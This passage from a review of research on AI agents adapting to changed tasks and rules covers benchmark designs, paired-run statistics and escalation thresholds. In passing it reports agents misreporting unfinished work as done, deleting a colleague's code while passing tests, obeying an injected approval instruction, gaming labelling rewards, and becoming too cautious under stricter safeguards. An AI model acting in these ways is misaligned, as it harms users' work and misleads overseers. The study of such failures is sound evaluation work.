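OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate both with and without the change, but with the change it succeeded on fewer than a third of the tasks it completed without it. About 4.5 percentage points of its 24.79% success rate with the change came from pairs in which only the changed run succeeded. Some of those changes may have made the task easier. The other successes in those pairs were probably due to chance, since a model can act differently when it restarts from an identical state, and Huang and colleagues did not control that randomness.

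Chance matters more for retention than for the average drop. If a system solves every task half the time and a change is harmless, half of its successful unchanged runs will still have a failed partner, so its retention will be 50%. In general, we shouldn't expect chance alone to push retention below the system's unchanged success rate. GPT-6 Astra's unchanged success rate is about 67%, and its retention of 30.20% is far below that, so the changes clearly did damage. Kimi-K2.6's retention of 34.63% is above its unchanged success rate of 20.50%, so retention can't establish that the changes hurt it, although the fall in its success rate to 7.97% is good evidence that they did. Its higher retention also doesn't show that it copes with change better than GPT-6 Astra. Splitting some runs into two *unchanged* copies would measure how often their outcomes differ by chance.

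The timing of the change affected systems differently. From the first three timings to the last three, paired success fell by 20.05 points for GPT-6 Astra, 15.43 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 12.53 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It rose by 2.97 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 2.20 for Kimi-K2.6. Perhaps a late change invalidates more finished work when the agent is more capable. But a later change also comes after a longer conversation and leaves less work remaining, and the experiment does not vary these factors separately.

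Some changes were much harder than others. Kimi-K3 reached 63.5% paired success when a user had added code in the region the agent needed to edit, and GPT-6 Astra reached 57.3% when a colleague had changed something that the agent's code depended on only indirectly. Every system scored zero on two other kinds of change. In one, a tool, permission or session changed so that earlier ways of calling the tool no longer worked. In the other, the agent's evidence was out of date, and the agent needed to check the current state before accepting its own work as finished.

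A paired score is zero whenever the unchanged run fails, whatever happens in the changed one, so the zeros for these two situations don't show that today's agents cannot handle them. Huang and colleagues give full records for 24 cases run with GPT-5.6 Sol, including four from these two kinds, and all four also failed with nothing changed. Stale evidence may well be a serious weakness, but the scores would also be zero if the agents couldn't do the tasks in the first place.

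### How much of the drop comes from stricter scoring

The changed run also has to pass more checks than the unchanged one. Both runs must pass the task's tests and a preservation check, which requires that valid existing behaviour survives, and neither may cause a prohibited side effect. After the change, the agent must also carry out any required repair steps in order and inspect the current state before its first edit and again after its last. An agent could therefore produce correct code and still fail because it made an edit before inspecting the current state.

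Huang and colleagues did not re-score the runs without these extra checks, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 67.35% to 24.79% the checks explain. Their 24 detailed cases give a partial answer. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 11 of these cases when nothing changed, and in 4 of those 11 after a change. The other 7 all failed the preservation check, which applies to both runs, so dropping the checks that apply only after a change would not have made any of them a success.

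Preservation requires more after a change, though, because there is more to preserve. Five of the seven lost cases still passed the task tests. If only those tests counted, GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept 9 of its 11 successes (82%) instead of 4 (36%). In this small sample, most of the loss therefore comes from counting damage that the original tests would miss.

An agent that does the requested work but violates another requirement should usually be counted as having failed to adapt. In a case from the web framework Django, a colleague had added a way for other code to control when certain database operations may be combined. The agent first used this addition and then deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, but any code relying on the colleague's work would have broken. In a case from Fluentd, which collects log data, the agent's repair accepted a confirmation from a worker process that had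 already been replaced. A case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, is less convincing. The agent made the requested correction but also edited a test file outside the permitted area. Many programmers would routinely add a test, so this edit is hard to regard as a failure to adapt.

In experiments on five systems, Huang and colleagues first told the agent that something had changed, then also gave it a read-only view of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised paired success by 5.98 to 8.71 percentage points. Removing the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five systems, which suggests that outdated statements in an agent's own history mislead it. For Qwen3.8-27B, paired success rose from 4.34% to at least 10.89%, not far below its 13.17% success on unchanged tasks, so the stricter checks can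 evidently be passed. However, a shorter history might also have helped the unchanged runs, so the improvement is not a measure of adaptation alone.

Running out of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, explains little. Each continuation had a budget of one million tokens. Raising it to four million helped somewhat, but going from four to sixteen million added less than 0.3 points.

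### A harder situation or a change midway

Performance may also drop after a change because the new situation is harder, even for a system that starts in it. The shop could test this with a third run in which the new policy applies from the start. If the assistant succeeds in 80% of requests under the old policy, 60% under the new one and 50% when the policy changes midway, then 20 of the 30 lost points come from the harder policy and 10 from the switch.

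*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of adaptation in simulated robots. Its main experiment has 8,000 matched pairs of runs for each of 14 robot control models. In both runs of a pair, the robot makes exactly the same movements until something changes in one of them, such as an object's position or the camera angle. The change lowered success rates by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, depending on the model. SmolVLA had the smallest drop, but only because it succeeded in just 26.1% of unchanged runs. It lost 56.1% of those successes, the largest share of any model. MolmoAct2's success rate fell slightly more, by 13.4 points, but it kept 79% of its successes.

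Zhang and colleagues also tested three models with the camera in its new position from the beginning, using 1,000 cases per model.

| Model | Original view | New view from the start | View changes midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

X-VLA can barely work from the new angle, so its collapse after a midway change has little to do with how quickly it adapts. All three models did somewhat better when the angle changed midway than when it was new from the start, because the robot could first make progress in the familiar view. A mid-task change is therefore not always harder.

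The switch itself caused some failures that the averages don't show. In 84 of the 3,000 combinations of model and case, the robot succeeded in the original view and also when it started in the new one, but failed when the view changed midway. Outdated plans could explain only some of these failures. Robots often plan several movements ahead and keep carrying out the old plan after the scene has changed, but in 13 of the 84 cases the robot carried out no old movements after the change. Huang and colleagues' coding test has no run that starts with the new requirements, so it cannot separate requirements that are hard from requirements that arrived at a bad moment.

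### Breaking the assumption behind a success

Agents solve the same task in different ways, so a test designer who wants to make a change that matters has to know what the agent being tested relies on. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes AGNI, an automated pipeline that identifies what an agent relies on from its successful runs. AGNI works on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer terminal.

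First, an agent attempts an ordinary task eight times, and the pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. A language model then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions that the successful ones relied on, such as that a folder is writable or that a command works as usual. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, and another step builds the altered environment. The instruction and the standard for success stay the same. The pipeline keeps an altered task only if the original reference solution now fails, a revised one passes, and an agent can still solve the task in at least one of eight fresh attempts. Finally, a model reads these attempts and rejects the task if the agent cheats in any of them or succeeds in any without showing signs of adapting.

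In one task, an agent has to count the errors and warnings in some log files. The altered environment stores the same text in a different encoding, which puts extra bytes between the letters. The usual search command runs normally but finds nothing, because using it assumes an encoding that the files no longer have.

AGNI's test differs slightly from a change of policy during a request, because the alteration is in place before the agent begins and the agent encounters it partway through. The agent has to give up an expectation it brought to the task, but nothing it has already seen goes out of date, and it has no work from an earlier situation to undo.

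Singh and colleagues tested seven models five times on each task, in three sets containing 345 pairs in all.

| Task set | Original, average | Altered, average | Adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-eval (140 pairs) | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 points |
| TB-Lite (118 pairs) | 63.6% | 37.6% | 26.0 points |
| TB-2 (87 pairs) | 56.2% | 39.8% | 16.5 points |

On ET-eval, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% on ordinary tasks to 74.5% on tasks that changed unexpectedly partway through. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell only from 89.4% to 74.2%. An operator choosing between GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash based on ordinary tasks would have chosen GPT-5.4-mini, which did worse when tasks changed.

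More reasoning before each action helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the altered ET-eval tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9% at its high one. But Kimi-2.6 peaked at 74.7% at the medium setting and fell to 70.8% at the high one.

To build these tests, GPT-5.5 made the first attempts, found the assumptions, designed and built the alterations, and selected which tasks to keep. The final sets therefore exclude any altered task that GPT-5.5 failed in all eight attempts, which should raise its score. But the alterations target its own ways of working, which should lower its score. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so comparisons between GPT-5.5 and the other models need caution.

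Comparisons among the other six models are safer. They encountered the changed part of the environment in at least 90.7% of their attempts, so the changes did not obstruct only GPT-5.5's usual approach. But the pipeline discards every change that leaves the reference solution working, and Singh and colleagues then deliberately chose a mix of easy and hard changes. The 30.7-point gap therefore does not predict how the next software update will affect an agent.

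### Telling the agent what has changed

A tester can measure how much of the drop in success comes from not knowing about the change by adding a run in which the instruction describes it. Suppose the refund assistant succeeds in 80% of cases originally, 50% after the policy changes, and 70% after the change when it is told the new rule in advance. Disclosing the rule restores (70 − 50) / (80 − 50), or two thirds, of the drop.

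Singh and colleagues ran this test on ET-eval. They told the agents exactly what had changed but not how to respond. Disclosure recovered 71.7% of the loss on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across models. These agents could mostly do the altered tasks once they knew about the change.

This doesn't mean the agents failed to notice the change in 71.7% of the lost cases. An agent might reopen the policy page and notice unfamiliar wording without understanding that it may no longer pay directly. Telling it the new rule would prevent that mistake too, even though it had noticed a difference. Disclosure explains what changed as well as warning that something did. It also comes before the agent starts, so the agent doesn't waste effort on a method that won't work.

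The third of the drop in success that remains after disclosure is also an imperfect measure of poor response. Some of it may occur because the altered task takes more steps or is harder for anyone. This share is also a ratio of two differences, so it becomes unreliable when the original drop is small. If success falls only from 80% to 78%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the disclosed runs changes the share by 50 percentage points.

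A vaguer warning would help to show whether the assistant fails to notice the change or fails to understand it. The shop could tell the assistant only that the refund policy has changed, leaving it to find out how. If that recovered most of the lost performance, the main problem would be that the assistant doesn't check for changes. If the assistant improved only when given the new rule, the problem would be in finding or understanding that rule.

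### From noticing to a new plan

The step-by-step records of the agents' attempts show more directly where they went wrong. For each attempt at an altered ET-eval task, a GPT-5.5 judge marked whether the agent recognised that something was unexpected, identified the cause, and found a way past it.

GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok-4.20 recognised the anomaly about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. GPT-5.5 then identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and successfully changed its method in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.5 succeeded on these tasks 74.5% of the time and Grok-4.20 35.5%, and this difference arose almost entirely after both had noticed a problem.

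Weaker agents often repeated failed approaches. Grok-4.20 did so at least once, with at most superficial changes, in 40.7% of its attempts, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. Mistral-Large-3 declared itself finished immediately after a failed or incomplete step in 31% of attempts, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5. Stronger agents also made mistakes like these. In one attempt at the log-file task, GPT-5.5 found the zero counts suspicious but repeated its search without considering the encoding, then reported that the logs contained no errors. In another attempt, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and got the counts right.

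Identifying the cause of an obstacle before changing method seems to help. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of the tasks when it changed its method after a diagnosis and 20% when it changed without one. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%. Some of this difference may arise because simple obstacles are easier both to diagnose and to get around.

The judge is a weak point in this evidence. It was the same model as one of the agents it judged, and it could see whether each attempt had passed. Singh and colleagues required it to base its labels on the agent's commands and visible reasoning, not on the final result, but the result could still have influenced how it labelled ambiguous steps.

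### Training agents to adapt

Singh and colleagues tested whether practice on ordinary tasks makes an agent more adaptable. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that pass the task's tests. They also tried replacing half of the ordinary training tasks with altered versions, either of the tasks the model was practising on or of other ordinary tasks.

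| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original ET-eval tasks | Altered ET-eval tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% |

Ordinary training raised both success rates but widened the adaptation gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points, because the model improved far more on tasks that resembled its training. The gap alone would suggest that the training made the model worse, and a model that failed every task would have a gap of zero. Testers therefore need to report both success rates with the gap.

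Training on altered tasks more than doubled success on the altered test tasks, with almost no loss on the original ones. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same pipeline generated the obstacles for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of obstacles GPT-5.5 generates. On TB-Lite, which takes its tasks from a different source but uses the same pipeline, success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

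Singh and colleagues then had the agent label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction to the already trained model raised its success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. A model trained with the labels from the start reached 37.9%, and its reward still depended only on whether the task succeeded.

Rewarding adaptive behaviour directly worked less well. One scheme gave the agent extra credit if it labelled a failure for diagnosis or revision and then tried a new fix. The share of failures it labelled this way rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but the share of its commands that failed also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2%, and its success rate on altered tasks fell to 25.1%.

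## Changes that should leave behaviour alone, and adaptation over many tasks

SWE-Shift and AGNI contain only changes that require an agent to act differently. An agent can also fail by reacting to a change that doesn't matter, such as a customer writing "still nothing here" instead of "my parcel hasn't arrived". This gives four possible outcomes, since a change may or may not matter and the agent may or may not react to it.

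| | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant change | Warranted change: the shop starts requiring a replacement offer, and the assistant makes one | Missed adaptation: the shop starts requiring a replacement offer, and the assistant still pays at once |
| Irrelevant change | Unwarranted change: the customer rephrases the request, and the assistant refuses a refund it would have paid | Stability: the customer rephrases the request, and the assistant makes the same decision |

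To belong in the top left cell, a change in behaviour must also be the right one. An assistant that responds to the new policy by demanding a photograph of the customer's doorstep has changed its behaviour without adapting to the policy.

Suppose a tester has 100 requests in which a new fact, such as a signed delivery receipt, should change the decision from paying to refusing, and 100 in which the customer only rephrases the request. Assistant A reverses its decision whenever the text changes. With only two options, reversing is always right when the change is relevant, so A scores 100% on the relevant changes and 0% on the rephrasings. Assistant B reverses its decision in 85 of the relevant cases and 5 of the rephrased ones, so it scores 85% and 95%. A test made only of relevant changes would rank A first. With more options, A would sometimes switch to the wrong one, which would make its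 overreaction easier to spot, but many real decisions are between paying and not paying.

A test made only of irrelevant changes has the opposite flaw, since a system that never changes its decision gets a perfect score. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), for example, seven language models that judged other models' work kept their verdict on 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have affected it, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Even the best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to change its verdict on more than two in five of the relevant edits.

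### Invariance and directional tests

An invariance test changes a detail that shouldn't matter and checks that the result stays the same. In a directional test, the change should matter, and the tester specifies in advance which way the result should move. Both tests compare two results with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct result for either input. If two wordings of the same refund request lead to different decisions, at least one decision is wrong. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. A system can still pass if it makes the same mistake both times.

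In *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) combined both kinds of test in a general method for testing language software. They used tweets to airlines to test commercial tools that rate text as positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another shouldn't affect the rating, but Google's tool failed this test in 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" shouldn't make the rating more positive, but Google's tool failed this directional test in 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8%.

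Whether an edit should change a model's answer can depend on where it is made. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Replacing a person's name in both questions shouldn't change the answer, but the models failed in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question makes the questions different, and the models failed in 35.1% and 30.1% of those cases.

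Tests of agents need a looser definition of sameness, because two good runs rarely contain the same text or the same sequence of tool calls. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) therefore compares the final state of the system, such as whether the agent booked the meeting. The refund assistant, for example, can safely change its greeting as long as it makes the same payment. A tester should also compare escalations, which the final state doesn't show.

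*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) warns that a paraphrase meant to be harmless can accidentally change the meaning. For example, "my parcel is lost" claims more than "my parcel hasn't arrived", and an assistant may have good reason to treat them differently. The assistant's decision can also vary by chance. If it differs in 4% of identical reruns and 6% of rephrased ones, the new wording accounts for only about two of those six percentage points.

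### Wording, people and tool descriptions

In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 19 science and mathematics problems, and included a rerun with each problem unchanged. They also reworded each problem in several ways, such as reordering the facts or presenting it as a business task. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave answers of effectively the same quality in 79.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B.

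De Zarzà and colleagues measured quality by how closely the text of an answer resembled a reference solution, so an equally correct answer in different words could count as unstable. Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers resembled the reference solutions less on average, scoring 0.514 compared with 0.667 for Hermes-4-70B, so its stability does not show that its answers were better. The researchers reasonably conclude that larger models are not more robust, but 19 problems give little basis for saying that smaller models are more robust.

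Paraphrases and synonyms seem to disturb agents more than other edits of similar severity. *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared them with reordering, reformatting and added distractions, after matching the edits for severity. Across ten language models and about 11,150 question variants, paraphrases and synonyms produced an inconsistency rate 19.69 percentage points higher than the other edits did. The difference was 11.10 points when Qwen models were excluded. Some of this extra inconsistency may be warranted, since paraphrases are the edits most likely to alter the meaning slightly.

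A customer may also add an emotional story that has no bearing on the rules. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models on decisions in healthcare, finance and education, making both irrelevant and relevant changes to the cases. In one case, the rules require a credit score of 680 to refinance a mortgage, and the applicant has 672. They tested this case with a vivid account of hardship, with an equally long passage on a topic such as a botanical garden, and with the score raised to 700. Only the higher score should change the decision.

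The stories had almost no effect. Chun and Elkins report a Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two proportions, of 0.003, or roughly 0.15 percentage points when about half of applications succeed. For people in comparable situations, they cite values of 0.3 to 0.8, or about 15 to 36 points at the same success rate. The models responded correctly to 82.2% of the changes in evidence, so rigidity alone does not explain the result.

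The stories contained no relevant facts by design, but a real customer's complaint about a terrible week might include one, such as that a neighbour took in the parcel. Resisting sympathy is also different from resisting manipulation, as seven of the eight models obeyed an inserted direct instruction to approve the application regardless.

Tests that swap identities need similar care. In an example from *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a model changes its advice from buying a share to holding it when the same company figures come from a different analyst. An analyst's credentials can be legitimate evidence, so this is less clearly an error than a refund decision that depends on the customer's name. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) swaps names in call transcripts, but one swap, from "monica" to "dmitri volkov", changes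 the apparent gender and origin and adds a surname. A different score wouldn't show which of these changes mattered.

Tool descriptions are another source of irrelevant changes for agents. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay et al., 2026) offers a useful rule for identifying these changes: the tool must still do the same thing, and the correct call must stay the same. Renaming a field from "amount" to "refund_amount" would qualify if the assistant can see the new name.

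Even tiny edits can change how small models behave. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), slight misspellings in tool names cut the rate at which Llama3.1-8B chose the right tool from 58.1% to 37.1%, although the tool descriptions were intact. This model is small and old by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the strongest agents. The wording of tool descriptions can also matter. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a study by Faghih and colleagues in which rewording them changed how often models used a tool by a factor of ten.

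*AgentPerturb* (2026) tests a wider range of tool edits on one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description hurt the model more than adding a fake tool or removing a real one, each of which lowered its score by only about five percentage points. However, one of the replacement descriptions falsely claimed that a tool could read only certain types of file. An agent that avoids the tool because of that claim is responding sensibly, so this result mixes overreaction with justified caution.

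Agents also sometimes fail to change their behaviour when they should, even after understanding that a rule has changed. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems, most of them models that choose from a supplied list of actions in a single pass, and one slower reasoning model. They asked each system factual questions about a situation and, separately, what to do next. When systems read an edited policy correctly, they acted on it in only 22% to 72% of cases. In the refund example, the assistant would answer that the policy requires a replacement offer but still choose to pay the refund. Showing it the policy more prominently would probably not help much, because it has already read the rule correctly.

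### Measuring the speed of adaptation

After a policy changes, a deployed assistant may do badly at first and then recover over many requests. Four numbers describe this. The initial drop is the success rate before the change minus the rate just after it. The time to return is the number of tasks or batches before success returns to its earlier level. The final level is the success rate at the end of the test. The accumulated loss is the sum of the shortfalls from the earlier level between the change and the end of the test.

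Suppose two refund assistants each handle 80 of every 100 requests correctly until the policy changes. They then handle five more batches of 100.

| Correct in each batch after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50 | 62 | 74 | 80 | 80 |
| Assistant B | 60 | 66 | 70 | 72 | 72 |

Assistant A first drops by 30 points and returns to its earlier level in the fourth batch, losing 30 + 18 + 6 = 54 requests in total. Assistant B drops by only 20 points but settles at 72%, losing 20 + 14 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 60 requests. If the test had stopped after three batches, B would have looked better, with 44 lost requests to A's 54. The tester should therefore fix the length of the test in advance and report whether performance was still rising when it ended.

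The level before the change isn't always the right target for recovery. An assistant that learns from experience might have reached 86% by the fifth batch if the policy had stayed the same, so a return to 80% would be only a partial recovery. The later requests may also be easier or harder than the earlier ones. Running the same series without the change provides a baseline that accounts for both learning and differences in difficulty.

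Measures of this kind predate current agents. In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA began funding research on open-world novelty through a programme called SAIL-ON. Researchers put agents into games and simulations where unfamiliar objects or rules appeared without warning. They separately scored how reliably an agent detected the novelty and how well it performed afterwards, and they counted false alarms raised before anything had changed.

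### When an agent's own notes go out of date

An agent that keeps notes between tasks can reuse what it has learned, but a change may make some of the notes wrong. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ReScopeBench, a benchmark of 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as cinema booking and course registration. In each application, an agent works through 16 to 32 tasks, during which one to three unannounced changes occur. Resource limits discourage it from looking everything up again each time.

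Each of 20 models went through every series twice, once keeping its notes and history and once losing them after each task. Keeping them helped a great deal. The strongest model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 25.86 out of 100 without them and 81.12 with them. On the first task affected by each change, it scored 50.37 with them.

Huang, Guo and colleagues track the advantage that notes give, measured as the score with notes minus the score without them. After structural changes, which moved or renamed resources in the application, this advantage fell by 35.98 points from the task before the change to the first affected task. After tool changes, which altered the tools or sequence of tools that could complete an operation, it fell by 36.63 points. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was only 0.16 points below its earlier level after structural changes, but still 8.69 points below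 after tool changes.

Huang, Guo and colleagues caution that these are descriptive comparisons across different groups of environments, so they don't show that agents find new tool procedures harder to learn than new locations. The structural result comes from four changes and the tool result from only two, one in course registration and one in purchasing, so a single awkward application could account for the slower recovery after tool changes. The figures also measure the advantage over an agent without notes, so a full return of that advantage doesn't mean that the agents completed as many tasks as before.

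The researchers checked agents' notes in 487 cases where the notes had been right before a change, scoring the facts that changed separately from those that stayed true. The notes contained 21.47% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 64.63% after the fourth. They kept 88% to 91% of the facts that were still true. In terms of the two-by-two table, missed adaptation was therefore much more common than unwarranted change.

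Some of the delay was reasonable, because an agent can't correct a note before it sees evidence that the note is wrong. In the file-management application, the agents had not looked up 101 of the 122 changed facts by the end of the first affected task. Three tasks later, they had looked up all but 4, yet 26 of the facts they had looked up were missing or wrong in their notes. Of those 26, 14 had been correct in the notes earlier. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recorded some new identifiers in one place but left the old ones in another, so its notes contradicted each other.

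The models' rankings for updating their notes promptly also differed from their rankings for eventual recovery. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second in how early its notes became fully correct, but only tenth in how many updates it had recorded after the first affected task. GPT-6 Astra also scored all the notes. A second OpenAI model agreed with about 99% of its judgments, which shows that the scoring was consistent but not that it was right.

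### Hidden rules that change without notice

In ReScopeBench, agents can look up the new facts if they think to check. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the rule itself is hidden, and agents must infer it from results. Each of the 256 scenarios is set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing and has 12 batches of eight cases. The agent sees measurements for each case and chooses one of four actions of increasing strength. Before each batch, it can also test cases of its own design to see how well each action would work.

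After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the measurements that matter stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third is reversed. The agent is not told about these changes. For the refund assistant, this would be like the carrier's region no longer predicting lost parcels, the parcel's weight starting to predict them, and a long gap in the tracking record becoming a sign that the parcel was safe.

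Wang and colleagues score decisions on a scale where random choices average 0 and the best possible choices get 100. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models at 67.25, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.87. Two small models barely learned the original rule, so their scores had little room to fall. The other six lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the rule changed. In the last two batches, they were still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below their earlier levels.

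The test ends five to seven batches after the change, so it can't show whether the agents would have recovered with more time. But they had about as many batches to learn the new rule as they had for the old one. None of the four settings Wang and colleagues compare starts with the new rule, so some of the lasting loss could be because the new rule is harder to learn.

The agents' descriptions of the rules suggest that outdated beliefs were part of the problem. In 36.3% of the scenarios where the comparison was possible, an agent gave the same description before and after the change. Agents noticed a replaced factor more reliably than a reversed one. In 17.7% of scenarios, they identified the replacement completely but missed the reversal, while the opposite happened in only 4.1%.

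When Wang and colleagues required agents to test before every batch, the average number of distinct test cases rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. When they instead let agents keep the details of past cases, which the normal setting deletes, the average score rose by 9.4 points. Real agents often have such a log, so the normal setting probably understates what they could do. However, Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the log, perhaps because it relied on results from before the change and tested less.

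### The same model with better instructions

If a record of past cases can add nine points, some of a model's apparent ability to adapt depends on the information available to it. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) held the model fixed and varied only its operating context, meaning its instructions, tool descriptions, reference material and safeguards. The 300 evaluations, of 25 turns each, covered customer support, healthcare claims and legal drafting, with agents using GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

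| Context | Overall behaviour (0–10) | Tool use (0–10) | Critical failures per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor: vague role, weak tool guidance | 3.15 | 3.46 | 4.11 |
| Structured: clear role, well-described tools, reference material | 5.49 | 6.25 | 1.33 |
| Hardened: structured, plus stricter safeguards | 5.16 | 5.82 | 1.56 |

Clearer information made a large difference, but adding safeguards to it didn't improve behaviour further. Bousetouane suggests that the extra refusals and confirmation steps made the agents too cautious in borderline cases. The fall from 5.49 to 5.16 is also small and may be due to chance.

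Bousetouane also reports that specific qualities of the context predict specific behaviour. For example, better reference material correlates with fewer invented facts (0.63). But the structured context improved almost everything at once, so nearly any quality would correlate with nearly any improvement. Separating their effects would require changing one quality at a time. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software scored both the contexts and the behaviour, so an independent replication would be valuable.

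The study changed the contexts between evaluations, not during them, so it doesn't measure adaptation directly, but it does show that unclear writing can distort such a measurement. If the shop replaces a clear refund policy with a badly written one, its assistant may do worse because of the writing, even if it would have followed the same rule easily had it been clearly written. Testers measuring adaptation should therefore make the old and new versions equally clear.

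## When handing a case to a person is justified

An assistant that is unsure whether a parcel is lost, or what a new refund policy requires, can avoid a mistake by asking a clerk. But the clerk's time costs money, and an assistant that asks about everything saves the shop no work. The more a mistake would cost compared with a check, the surer the assistant should be before acting alone.

### Deriving the threshold

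Suppose a mistaken refund for a cheaper missing parcel costs the shop $40 and a clerk's check costs $5. If the assistant is right with probability p, acting alone costs (1 − p) × $40 on average. Asking costs $5, assuming the clerk always finds out the truth. The two costs are equal when 1 − p = 5/40, so the assistant should act alone only when p is above 0.875. In general, the escalation threshold is 1 − (review cost / error cost). For the $80 parcel and $8 check in the original example, the threshold is 0.9, so the assistant was right to ask at 80% confidence.

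Real clerks make mistakes too. If the clerk is wrong in 5% of cases, and those mistakes also cost $40, asking costs $5 + 0.05 × $40 = $7 on average and the threshold falls to 1 − 7/40 = 0.825. An assistant that is 85% sure should then act, because acting costs $6 on average, although it should ask an infallible clerk, which would cost only $5. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same rule for an AI agent that can hand its work to a stronger model. The threshold is q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and L is the cost of an error. With the clerk's figures, the threshold is 0.95 − 5/40 = 0.825.

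Under this formula, the threshold can never exceed q. An assistant that is 96% sure should act alone even if a mistake would cost a million dollars, because the clerk is wrong more often. That makes sense only if the clerk starts from scratch and knows nothing the assistant doesn't. A clerk who reads the assistant's evidence and then phones the carrier may be more reliable than either alone. But assistants tend to escalate difficult cases, and a clerk who is right about 95% of all parcels may do worse on those, so the shop needs to measure the clerk's accuracy on escalated cases.

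### What the formula leaves out

If waiting for a clerk costs the shop $2 in lost goodwill, asking the fallible clerk costs $9 and the threshold drops to 0.775. A mistake also costs less if the shop can undo it. If the shop can easily recover half of its mistaken refunds, the average mistake costs $20 and the threshold, ignoring delay, is 0.70. If a mistake costs $400, the threshold is about 0.94. Irreversible harm is often hard to price, but above a few hundred dollars the exact price barely affects the threshold, which is already close to its maximum of 0.95.

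In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated both costs for content moderation at an advertising-technology company. They based the review cost on reviewers' time and wages, and the error cost on the business lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. With well-calibrated scores, the simple formula then gives a threshold of 0.36, so the system should sometimes act on an answer that is more likely wrong than right. However, the cost function they minimised adds the cost of every error that gets through and also subtracts the cost of every error caught. This overstates the benefit of catching an error and raises the implied threshold to 0.68.

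The formula also treats each case separately, but clerks have limited time. If 50 cases fall below the threshold and the clerks can check only 20, the assistant should send the 20 with the largest expected savings. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) assigned fraud cases to teams of nine simulated analysts in this way, taking account of how many cases each analyst could handle, and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

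Some decisions require a person's approval no matter how confident the assistant is. If the shop's rules require a manager to approve closing a customer's account, the assistant must ask the manager even when it is 99.9% sure the account should be closed. Software that blocks the action until the manager approves it is safer than relying on the assistant's judgment.

An agent can often look for more evidence before it acts or asks. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the $40 parcel is lost and can pay $1 to have the depot searched. There is a two-thirds chance that the search raises its confidence to 95% and a one-third chance that it lowers it to 50%. Its average confidence is still 80%, but it can now act in the first case, at an expected cost of $2, and ask an infallible clerk in the second, for $5. Searching first therefore costs $4 on average, including the search, compared with $5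 for asking immediately.

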